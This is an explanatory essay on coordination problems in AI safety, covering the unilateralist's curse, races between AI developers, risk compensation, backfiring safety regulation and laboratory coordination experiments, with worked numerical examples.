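Bostrom and colleagues also describe the curse as, in a sense, the reverse of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Under that theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. The five actors above would go wrong only 3% of the time if they took a vote, and about 1% of the time if they averaged their estimates and acted on the result. With the same information, they do far worse when the most optimistic of them decides.

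Safety actors rarely make independent errors, because they read the same papers and often talk to the same people. If half the variance in each actor's error is shared by all five, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action falls from 58% to 41%. But shared errors also make a majority vote, the best remedy, less reliable, and in this case it goes wrong 11% of the time.

### Plans that any one actor can spoil

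Some plans need everyone's cooperation, so a single pessimist can stop them. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with treaties that every signatory must ratify and with the veto in the United Nations Security Council, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than estimates of the common good.

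The same mathematics applies when a plan is good and any one actor can block it. Suppose a plan is worth +1 and needs five actors, each of whom has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a harmful one. The plan fails 58% of the time. The assurance contract that binds five developers only if all five sign therefore has a second weakness, because even a developer that shares the others' aims might misjudge the contract and refuse to sign. If any four signatures were enough, errors of judgment would stop the contract from taking effect only 18% of the time.

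An agreement to hold back can involve both problems at once. If a pause works only when five developers all keep a model off the market, any one of them can release it alone, and that release also spoils the pause. A campaigner who wants unanimous restraint and an analyst who worries about a lone release are therefore dealing with the same weakness.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people acting out of concern for the common good. Each person should become less willing to act alone, or to spoil a plan alone, by just enough that if everyone did the same, the group would not be biased towards acting or spoiling. There are three ways to do this.

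The first is deliberation, in which actors share their evidence and reasoning and may find that they no longer disagree. But talking takes time, and people who could all take the same step may not know of one another. If the dispute is about whether to reveal something dangerous, sharing the evidence may itself be the harmful act. People also often still disagree after hearing all the evidence and reasoning.

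The second route is for each actor to adjust their own estimate. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge. Real people seldom meet those conditions, but an actor can correct for the curse without communicating, as a careful bidder in an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth. The actor asks what the action would be worth if their own estimate were the highest, since that is when their decision matters.

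To calculate the correction, Bostrom and colleagues assume that true values also follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor who decides alone should then go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two actors could each go ahead, each should do so only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four actors the cutoff rises to 1. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, similarly find that when jurors see stronger or weaker evidence of guilt, the best rule they can all share is a fixed cutoff.

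If four actors use a cutoff of 1 instead of simply following their own estimates, the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 drops from 50% to 9%. However, the chance that nobody takes an action worth +0.5 rises from 1% to about 23%. An actor also needs a rough idea of how many others could act, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this kind of reasoning.

The third route is deference. Actors keep their own opinions but let the group, or somebody in it, decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, the risk stays at 16% however many people there are. More realistically, actors can follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can go ahead only if they think a majority would approve. This last rule works less well when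 people overestimate how many others share their view, but it still restrains an optimist who knows they are optimistic.

A vote raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to act can vote, the vote leaves out people who could have gained that ability but decided the project was a mistake. A vote among companies able to build the most advanced AI models, for example, would exclude anyone who stayed out because the business seemed too dangerous. Voters might also reasonably exclude a party that intends to go ahead whatever the result. The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023 raised the related question of how much weight a few people with the power to decide should give to everyone affected.

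### What it means that nobody else has acted

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that it applies only to irrational actors. The argument adapts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), which showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a larger jury more likely to convict an innocent person, because a rational juror considers what the others must believe for their own vote to decide the verdict.

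In a hypothetical case, five scientists each know of a discovery that any one of them could publish. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a 75% chance of judging correctly which. They all want the same result but cannot talk to one another.

1. Suppose that each scientist publishes whenever their own impression is favourable.
2. Consider a scientist with a favourable impression. If somebody else publishes, this scientist's choice changes nothing, so the only case that matters is the one in which the other four stay silent.
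3. By assumption, those four are silent because their impressions were unfavourable. With one favourable impression and four unfavourable ones, the chance that publication is good is 1 in 28, or just under 4%.
4. The scientist should therefore stay silent, which contradicts the rule in step 1.

For *n* scientists, each with accuracy *p*, the chance in step 3 is 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*n*−2)), which is below 50% for any group of three or more. So it is not an equilibrium for every scientist to follow their own impression, even if they know nothing about what the others think.

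But it can't be right for everyone always to stay silent. If they did, nobody could learn anything about the others' impressions from their silence, and a scientist with a favourable impression would be back to a 75% chance that publication is good. In the essay's equilibrium, scientists with unfavourable impressions stay silent and those with favourable ones publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists, each 75% accurate, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. The silence of the other 14 is then just enough evidence against publishing to leave that scientist undecided.

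The table compares this with other ways in which the 15 scientists could decide.

| How they decide | Somebody publishes when it is harmful | Nobody publishes when it would be useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each reasons from the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| One named scientist decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

When the scientists reason rationally, harm is no longer nearly certain, but the group is still wrong about 30% of the time on average. That is worse than letting a single scientist decide, even though the group has 15 times as much information. Adding scientists hardly helps, because somebody publishes a harmful discovery about 42% of the time however many there are. The essay calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends voting.

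Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that when identical actors can't communicate, the best strategy they can all share is always an equilibrium. He notes that they might do better if they had different roles. The named scientist in the table has such a role, but roles have to be set beforehand, which takes some communication.

Talking also removes much of the need for strategic reasoning. Duggan and Martinelli point out that if each juror's evidence amounts to a yes or a no, one straw vote is enough to share all of it. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) finds conditions under which jurors who can communicate do best by voting honestly, and a unanimity rule then outperforms the alternatives. Much of the damage in these models therefore comes from people having to guess what the others know.

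The argument from silence also assumes that the others have considered the question. An idea may be untried because others rejected it as bad, or because nobody else thought of it. Suppose each of the other four scientists has only a 50% chance of having made the discovery, and those who have made it would follow their own impressions. Given their silence, the chance that publication is good is then 44%, compared with 4% if all four had certainly made the discovery. If each has only a 25% chance of having made it, the chance that publication is good rises to 63%, and publishing is the better choice.

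The evidence on whether people reason this way is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many individuals voted strategically when a verdict had to be unanimous, though group decisions differed from what the theory predicted. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied unilateral decisions directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Participants often went ahead when the action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. Some held back because they didn't want to be solely responsible for a bad result, but participants usually still acted too often. This reluctance helped most when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

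Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a student's simulation of one of these games, fits rough formulas to the results of Lewis and colleagues. In groups of three, people wanted to be about 76% sure before acting, close to the best cutoff of 75%. In groups of 50 they still wanted only about 77%, when the best cutoff was about 97%. They seem to have hardly adjusted as the group grew. Firms that bid in auctions repeatedly can learn to correct for the winner's curse, but few people will face the same irreversible decision often enough to learn from it.

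### The case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably thought that a leak would be harmful, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues say it is too soon to judge some other cases, including physicists' choices in 1939 about revealing their work on nuclear fission.

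They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have approved of Ellsberg's leak. They also argue that the curse can be real and still have done good overall. If fear of authority made people too timid in the past, a bias towards acting alone would have helped correct that. They suspect that scientists are now less timid in this way, since science rewards originality and being first.

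*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, draws a stronger conclusion from the same concession. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Galileo, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. It argues that conformity, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that people already understand its dangers. It says anyone who opposes an action should point to specific harms.

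Most of these examples do not test the model, because the lone actors and their opponents had different aims. Tubman and the slaveholders, for example, were not disagreeing about what would serve a shared goal. A reader makes the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg in a comment on the essay. The essay's best example may be Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, because the doctors who resisted presumably also wanted their patients to live. A fair test would count failures, such as Austin's rabbits, as well as successes, but neither side offers such a count.

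The point about existing pressures is stronger. If people would lose their jobs for acting alone, they will do it only when they think the benefit is large, which has the same effect as a higher cutoff. Where such pressures are already strong, telling people to be more cautious could easily do harm.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument and asks where it matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Most new businesses fail, yet society benefits when entrepreneurs ignore the majority and try. Institutions can often turn individual errors to good use, and Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where they don't: in new technologies, in poorly regulated areas, and wherever there is a small chance of extreme harm. He places future AI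 in all three groups, though not the AI of 2016. Governments have since passed some AI laws, but given Armstrong's reasoning, it is still useful to ask whether anybody further along would catch a mistake in time.

A group that discourages lone action may also come to discourage dissent, which can silence people who are right and make the group's votes less informative. Another comment on the LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from a single guru. The other 10% have different beliefs and follow many different teachers, but agree that the guru is wrong. Because the majority all repeat one person's estimate, the minority's view rests on more independent estimates. The comment's advice is to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Safety actors could do this by writing down their estimates before discussing them, so that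 the first confident speaker is less likely to sway the rest.

### Publishing a dangerous finding as a warning

Suppose five teams of evaluators have each found a simple way to remove the safeguards from AI models that anyone can download. Publishing the method would warn developers and lawmakers, but it would also help criminals, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. All five teams want to reduce harm, and the true net value of publishing is −1. If each team publishes whenever its own estimate of that value is positive, there is a 58% chance that at least one will publish.

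If a team may publish only when a second team agrees, the chance of harmful publication falls to 18%. This rule would rarely block useful publication, since for a method worth +1, at least two teams would favour publishing 99.7% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the chance of harmful publication to 3%, but would also miss a useful warning 3% of the time.

Teams can also improve their own judgment. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* considers ten groups campaigning against the mistreatment of AI systems that might have morally significant experiences. Each must decide whether to turn the subject into a national political issue before the science is ready, and each has a 90% chance of judging this correctly. The chance that all ten get it right is only 35%. If each group raised its accuracy to 97% by asking critics inside and outside the organisation to look for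 flaws in its reasoning, the chance would rise to 74%. Even without the critics, a majority vote would be wrong less than 0.02% of the time if the groups' errors were independent.

The evaluators in the earlier volunteer's dilemma had the opposite problem. They all knew that publishing would help, but each waited for another to take on the burden. A team that sees four others staying silent may not know why. It should publish if the others are waiting for a volunteer, but probably hold back if they have concluded that publishing is harmful. The team can ask the others whether they have found something similar and why they haven't published it, without describing the method.

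Rewards and penalties also change the chance that somebody publishes. If the credit for publishing first is worth 0.5 to each team, on the same scale as the harm, a team will publish whenever its estimate is above −0.5, and that chance rises from 58% to 84%. If publishing instead carries a penalty of 1, perhaps because developers would cut off the team's access to new models, the chance falls to 11%. Laws that protect evaluators from retaliation would therefore encourage harmful warnings as well as useful ones, which is a reason to pair such laws with a way for evaluators to consult one another before they publish.

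Publication becomes more likely over time. If five more teams find the method, the chance that somebody publishes it rises to 82%, and teams that decided against publishing may also change their minds. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that being the first to act is evidence of acting too early. A team that expects the method to come out anyway could still use the delay to help developers prepare. It could also announce that the safeguards fail and give the method only to developers, which would provide much of the same warning as publication and let the teams publish the method later.

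## Models in which one actor's safety work is cancelled by another

One actor's well-chosen, well-executed precaution can leave the world hardly safer if others respond by taking more risk or were already the main source of danger. How much one actor's work helps depends on how separate contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining contributions to public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who provides them.

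Under the sum rule, contributions add up, as when several donors fund one institute. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone, as in a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. For example, if several teams look for a way to detect deception by AI models, and anyone can copy the best method, the other methods add nothing.

People have more reason to leave the work to others under some rules than under others. Under the sum rule, one person's contribution can replace another's. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can make up for a member who holds back, so that member suffers too. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is much milder in this case, though the group still gets only as much safety as its least concerned member will provide. The shortfall is worse than usual under the best-shot rule, which also describes the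 evaluators who each waited for another to publish. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that fit this pattern.

Suppose three AI developers have independent chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 of avoiding a disaster. If a disaster at any of them harms everybody, the chance that no disaster occurs is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.405. The table compares this with two other situations that use the same three numbers.

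| Situation | Chance of a good result | Weakest improves by 0.1 | One of the strongest improves by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three must avoid disaster | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.45 |
| A thief attacks only the least secure developer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| One success is enough for all | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1 |

Suppose three developers have independent success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and all three must succeed. An improvement at one developer is worth more the safer the other two are. Raising the weakest developer from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the probability that all three succeed by 0.081, while raising one of the strongest from 0.9 to 1 increases it by 0.045. The weakest developer could cancel that second gain by slipping from 0.5 to 0.45.

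Careful developers could share their safety methods with careless ones, but sharing some of these methods could make the careless developers more powerful as well as more careful. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures also advance AI capabilities, or need advanced capabilities to work.

### Trading safety for speed

The three developers above had fixed chances of avoiding disaster, but in a race, each developer's care depends on what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. That team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's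 safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*.

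1. Each team wins with probability 1/*n*.
2. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*µ*.
3. The cut also makes the team's AI more likely to fail in the cases where the team would have won anyway. This costs it *ε*/*n*.
4. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, every team chooses full safety.

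Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile. Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much caution as its lead allows, and its safety level is the size of the lead divided by *e*. A fully hostile leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster. With *µ* = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks:

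| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

On this account, an evaluator who publishes accurate scores for every developer's models could make a close race more dangerous. But the result is fragile. It reverses even in the same model if skill counts for little and enmity is moderate (*µ* and *e* both 0.5), where two teams run a 67% risk when everyone's capability is public and 78% when each knows only its own.

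The model also assumes that a developer with even the slightest lead is certain to win, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, relaxes both assumptions. When luck also helps decide the winner, cutting corners improves a developer's chances less. Rivals who learn that they are far apart then compete less hard, and this often outweighs the danger from rivals who learn that they are close, so public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. If the losers' systems can cause disasters too, the race gets more dangerous, partly because each developer relies on the others to be careful.

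The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and change how fast they develop AI at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

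If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race). If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so much depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on whether rivals can still respond to what they learn.

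### Safety research spent on performance

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which AI developers trade safety against performance. The announcement gives a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every developer about it, but a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Cyclists who wear helmets may do this too, but AI developers have the added motive of beating their rivals.

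A simple example shows how the whole benefit of safety work can disappear. Suppose a developer picks a performance level *p* and earns *p* unless a disaster wipes out its earnings. The chance of disaster is *kp*, so better safety methods mean a lower *k*. Expected earnings are *p*(1 − *kp*), which is highest at *p* = 1/(2*k*). The chance of disaster is then 1/2 for any *k*, because the developer responds to better safety methods by raising performance.

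If *k* is 0.1, the developer chooses a performance of 5 and runs a 50% risk. Research then halves *k* to 0.05. The developer could keep its performance at 5 and halve its risk, but it earns more on average by doubling its performance to 10, which brings the risk back to 50%.

The offset is complete here because of the particular formula for earnings and risk. Modeling Cooperation notes that risk compensation usually erodes only part of the benefit of safety technologies such as seatbelts, but that competition between AI companies can erode all of it. The benefit returns when developers reach a performance boundary, beyond which gains are prohibitively expensive. If performance in the example can't exceed 6, the breakthrough cuts the risk from 50% to 30%. If it can't exceed 4, the developer is at the boundary from the start, and its risk halves from 40% to 20%.

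Safety research may therefore do the most good where developers care least about safety, since they are already pushing performance as far as it will go. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, similarly finds that safety improvements start to reduce risk sooner when the rivals are more hostile. In its model, small improvements can raise total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions in Trager and colleagues' model.

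According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably improve safety unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

Safety research still has value in these models. Part of the cancelled safety gain goes to users as more capable systems at the same risk. A rule can also preserve the safety gain. If a regulator had capped performance at 5 in the example, the breakthrough would have halved the risk to 25%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing an equilibrium in more cases and racing in fewer, because firms that pause don't have to wait as long, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing.

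### More firms in the race

Competition can make a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) riskier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole devotes more of them to speed.

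When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to lose. According to a 2026 account from the Harris School of Public Policy, this is because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe. Suppose two firms race, with a 60% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 10. If there is no catastrophe, each has an equal chance of winning a single prize worth 10. Each firm's expected loss is then 4. If one firm dropped out and the risk fell to 50%, its expected loss would rise to 5, so it stays in. Both firms would prefer that neither raced. If one firm's exit cut the risk below 40%, leaving would be the better choice.

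The number of firms also determines whether extra computing power reduces the risk of catastrophe. Giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms it also lowers the risk, because firms spend enough of it on safety. A government that restricted computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore raise the risk.

Other assumptions can reverse the effect of adding firms. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams cut corners, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

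In the Chicago model, a firm that slows down alone leads its rivals to slow down too, if its commitment is credible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less encouraging. It models three developers during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating the programming behind AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the developers race, they get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If only one developer follows the rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the common rule's benefit.

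In Gan's model, more safety work doesn't make up for fast AI progress. Even if every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Slower progress helps because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. Without that learning, slower progress could increase the danger by prolonging exposure to risky systems.

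Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead. But in practice, open releases come late and leave some research private, and foreign rivals can use them too.

### Rules that let one company lean on another

A safety rule can also lead one company to do less because another must do more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies in a supply chain. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine and brings it to market. Each pays for the performance and safety it adds, and they share the revenue, which rises with both.

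In the simplest case, the companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and adding an amount of safety costs a company the square of that amount. Performance works the same way and can be left aside.

1. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, so the finished product has 0.5.
2. A regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.4, which it already does.
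3. If the generalist still adds 0.25, it gets half of 0.5 and pays 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.
4. If it adds nothing, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.4 alone. The generalist gets half of 0.4 and pays nothing, for a profit of 0.2.
5. The generalist therefore adds nothing, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. The specialist bears the cost. With a minimum of 0.4, its profit from safety falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. A minimum slightly above 0.5 would make the product safer than before, though the generalist would still contribute nothing.

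Regulating both companies can reverse the result. Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and 1 in the finished product. Safety doubles, and each company's profit from it rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies prefer this outcome, but without regulation neither could trust the other to do its part, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule of this kind backfires whenever costs follow a similar squared pattern and both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. Letting the companies renegotiate their revenue shares does not prevent this. But in the model, a rule never backfires if it binds only the generalist or if the companies would provide no safety without it.

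The result also depends on the generalist moving first and counting on the specialist to fill the gap. Laufer and colleagues leave open what happens when several companies compete at each stage. A specialist with a choice of suppliers might refuse a model that needs so much extra work. Still, lawmakers should be wary of legally requiring existing good practice only from the companies that adapt AI models. Such a rule may look harmless because everyone already complies.

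### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of a policy research paper, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark list five conditions that would make developers willing to take precautions together. They describe the difficulty only as a collective action problem, but each condition corresponds to part of the earlier game in which two developers choose a strong or a modest precaution. The table starts from the prisoner's dilemma version of that game.

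| Condition | What it changes in the game |
| --- | --- |
| High trust | Raises each developer's confidence that the other will be strong |
| Shared upside | Raises the 10 that each gets when both are strong |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0 for being strong alone |
| Low advantage | Lowers the 12 for being modest while the other is strong |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 6 that each gets when both are modest |

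Trust alone achieves nothing while the advantage stays at 12. Lowering it to 8 makes the game a stag hunt again, in which each developer needs to be 75% confident that its rival will cooperate. OpenAI gives the example of USB connectors, where a manufacturer that ignores the standard gains little because its product won't fit most devices.

The other conditions make cooperation easier. If the payoff for being strong alone is 3 instead of 0, the confidence needed falls to 60%. Market access rules can have this effect. Once the European Union required lead-free electronics, for example, manufacturers had little to fear from rivals that kept using lead solder. If the payoff for mutual modesty is also only 4, perhaps because an accident would discredit the whole industry, 33% confidence is enough.

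Before developers exchange assurances, they need to reduce the advantage of breaking them, or increase the shared benefit of cooperating, until each does better by cooperating when the other cooperates. Shared harm from accidents can also help, if a careless developer would suffer from its own accident even when its rival was careful.

### Direction, size and the choice of game

A formal model can prove that something is possible. The supply-chain example, for instance, shows that a minimum safety standard can reduce safety. Models can also indicate the direction of an effect, especially when the direction stays the same under different assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, and Emery and colleagues all find, under different assumptions, that more enmity never lowers the risk. The effect of knowing rivals' progress reverses from one model to another, so it is a much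 weaker basis for policy.

The sizes of these effects are even less reliable. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the numbers as illustrative. Gan also chose the strength of the contest between developers so that they would devote half their computing power to research. Removing the contest before any other cause of racing closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the share falls to 69%, and averaging over the different orders in which one could remove the causes reduces it to 44%.

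The mathematics cannot establish which model describes the situation that real developers or governments face. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players will race however terrible the catastrophe, because the same loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. This holds only if a player's own restraint does not change its expected loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause can reduce the danger, so a high enough risk stops the race.

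*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the prize, and that racing increases the dangers and makes opponents more likely to race. The numbers in its tables only rank the outcomes, and it warns against reading much into their particular values. Two governments that accepted the same mathematics could still rank the outcomes differently, and one would race while the other held back. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of Emery and colleagues' work, cautions against relying heavily on any single model, including its own, and urges readers to test the assumptions against real races.

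## Laboratory experiments on coordination

Players in laboratory experiments on coordination all know the payoffs, so when a group does badly, disagreement about them is not the reason.

### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran what became the standard test. Groups of 14 to 16 people played the same game repeatedly without talking. In each round, everyone chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice in the group affected everybody's pay. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives the payoff for one round in dollars:

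payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses effort level 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses level 1, but a player who chooses 7 when another chooses 1 earns only $0.10. The game is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort instead of two. Any level that everyone chooses is an equilibrium, because a player who goes above it loses 10 cents per step, while a player who goes below it saves 10 cents per step but loses 20.

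The groups did not start badly. In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. The experimenters announced the lowest choice after each round, and from the fourth round on it was 1 in all seven groups. Pairs did far better, as 12 of 14 pairs who stayed together reached 7. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), pools the fifth-round results of several such experiments:

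| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The drop from two players to three matters because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and even a group that small usually fails to coordinate.

Part of the explanation is that a player in a larger group needs more confidence in each of the others. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, a player should choose 7 only if there is more than a 50% chance that all of them will. In a group of 15, that takes about 95% confidence in each of the other 14.

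Crawford explains why the groups' choices kept falling after a reasonable start. In his model, people begin with different guesses and then move part of the way towards the last announced result, with some random variation. Suppose 15 people choose 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest choice will typically be about 3.3. If everyone then moves halfway towards it, the average falls to about 4.1, and any remaining variation produces another low choice that lowers the average again. In a pair, the lower choice is typically only 0.6 below the average, so the same adjustment lowers the average by 0.3. By the time people learn to predict one another, a large group has usually reached the lowest possible choice, and it stays there.

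Choices stop falling when the lowest one no longer sets the result. Crawford describes later experiments by van Huyck and colleagues in which groups of nine were paid according to their middle choice. These groups settled at the first round's middle choice, which was usually below the best level. A safety standard that works if most companies adopt it might behave similarly. One company that didn't adopt it could not make it fail, but a weak first version could stay in place for a long time.

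### Growing a group from a small core

Weber wanted to explain why large firms and communities often coordinate well even though large groups in the laboratory always failed to. Few of these firms and communities began large, so perhaps they learned to coordinate while they were small and kept doing so as they grew.

To test this, Weber gave the 12 students in each session a schedule showing when each would start playing. Two students played the minimum-effort game for the first five or six rounds. The others then joined, almost always one at a time, until all 12 were playing. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everybody knew this. In three sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about the earlier rounds. Five more groups had 12 players from the start.

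The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five groups that started large. It also fell to 1 in all three groups with uninformed newcomers by the time they had eight members. In the nine groups with informed newcomers, the lowest choice in the first round with all 12 members playing was 7 in three groups, between 3 and 5 in three, and 1 in three.

Growth with a visible history therefore helped, but far from reliably. The statistical evidence is also modest. If each session counts as one observation, chance alone would produce differences this large somewhat less than 10% of the time. Still, the contrast between 7 and 1 is hard to dismiss, because no group of this size had coordinated at the highest level in earlier experiments.

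The pace of growth seems to matter too. In a related experiment, Weber let a participant acting as manager decide when to add people. All four managers expanded too fast and saw the lowest choice drop. Two of them started again, grew more slowly, and each reached 12 players, with a lowest choice of 6 in one group and 7 in the other. In one of the original sessions, players came to expect the lowest choice to fall by one whenever someone joined, and some lowered their own choices in anticipation.

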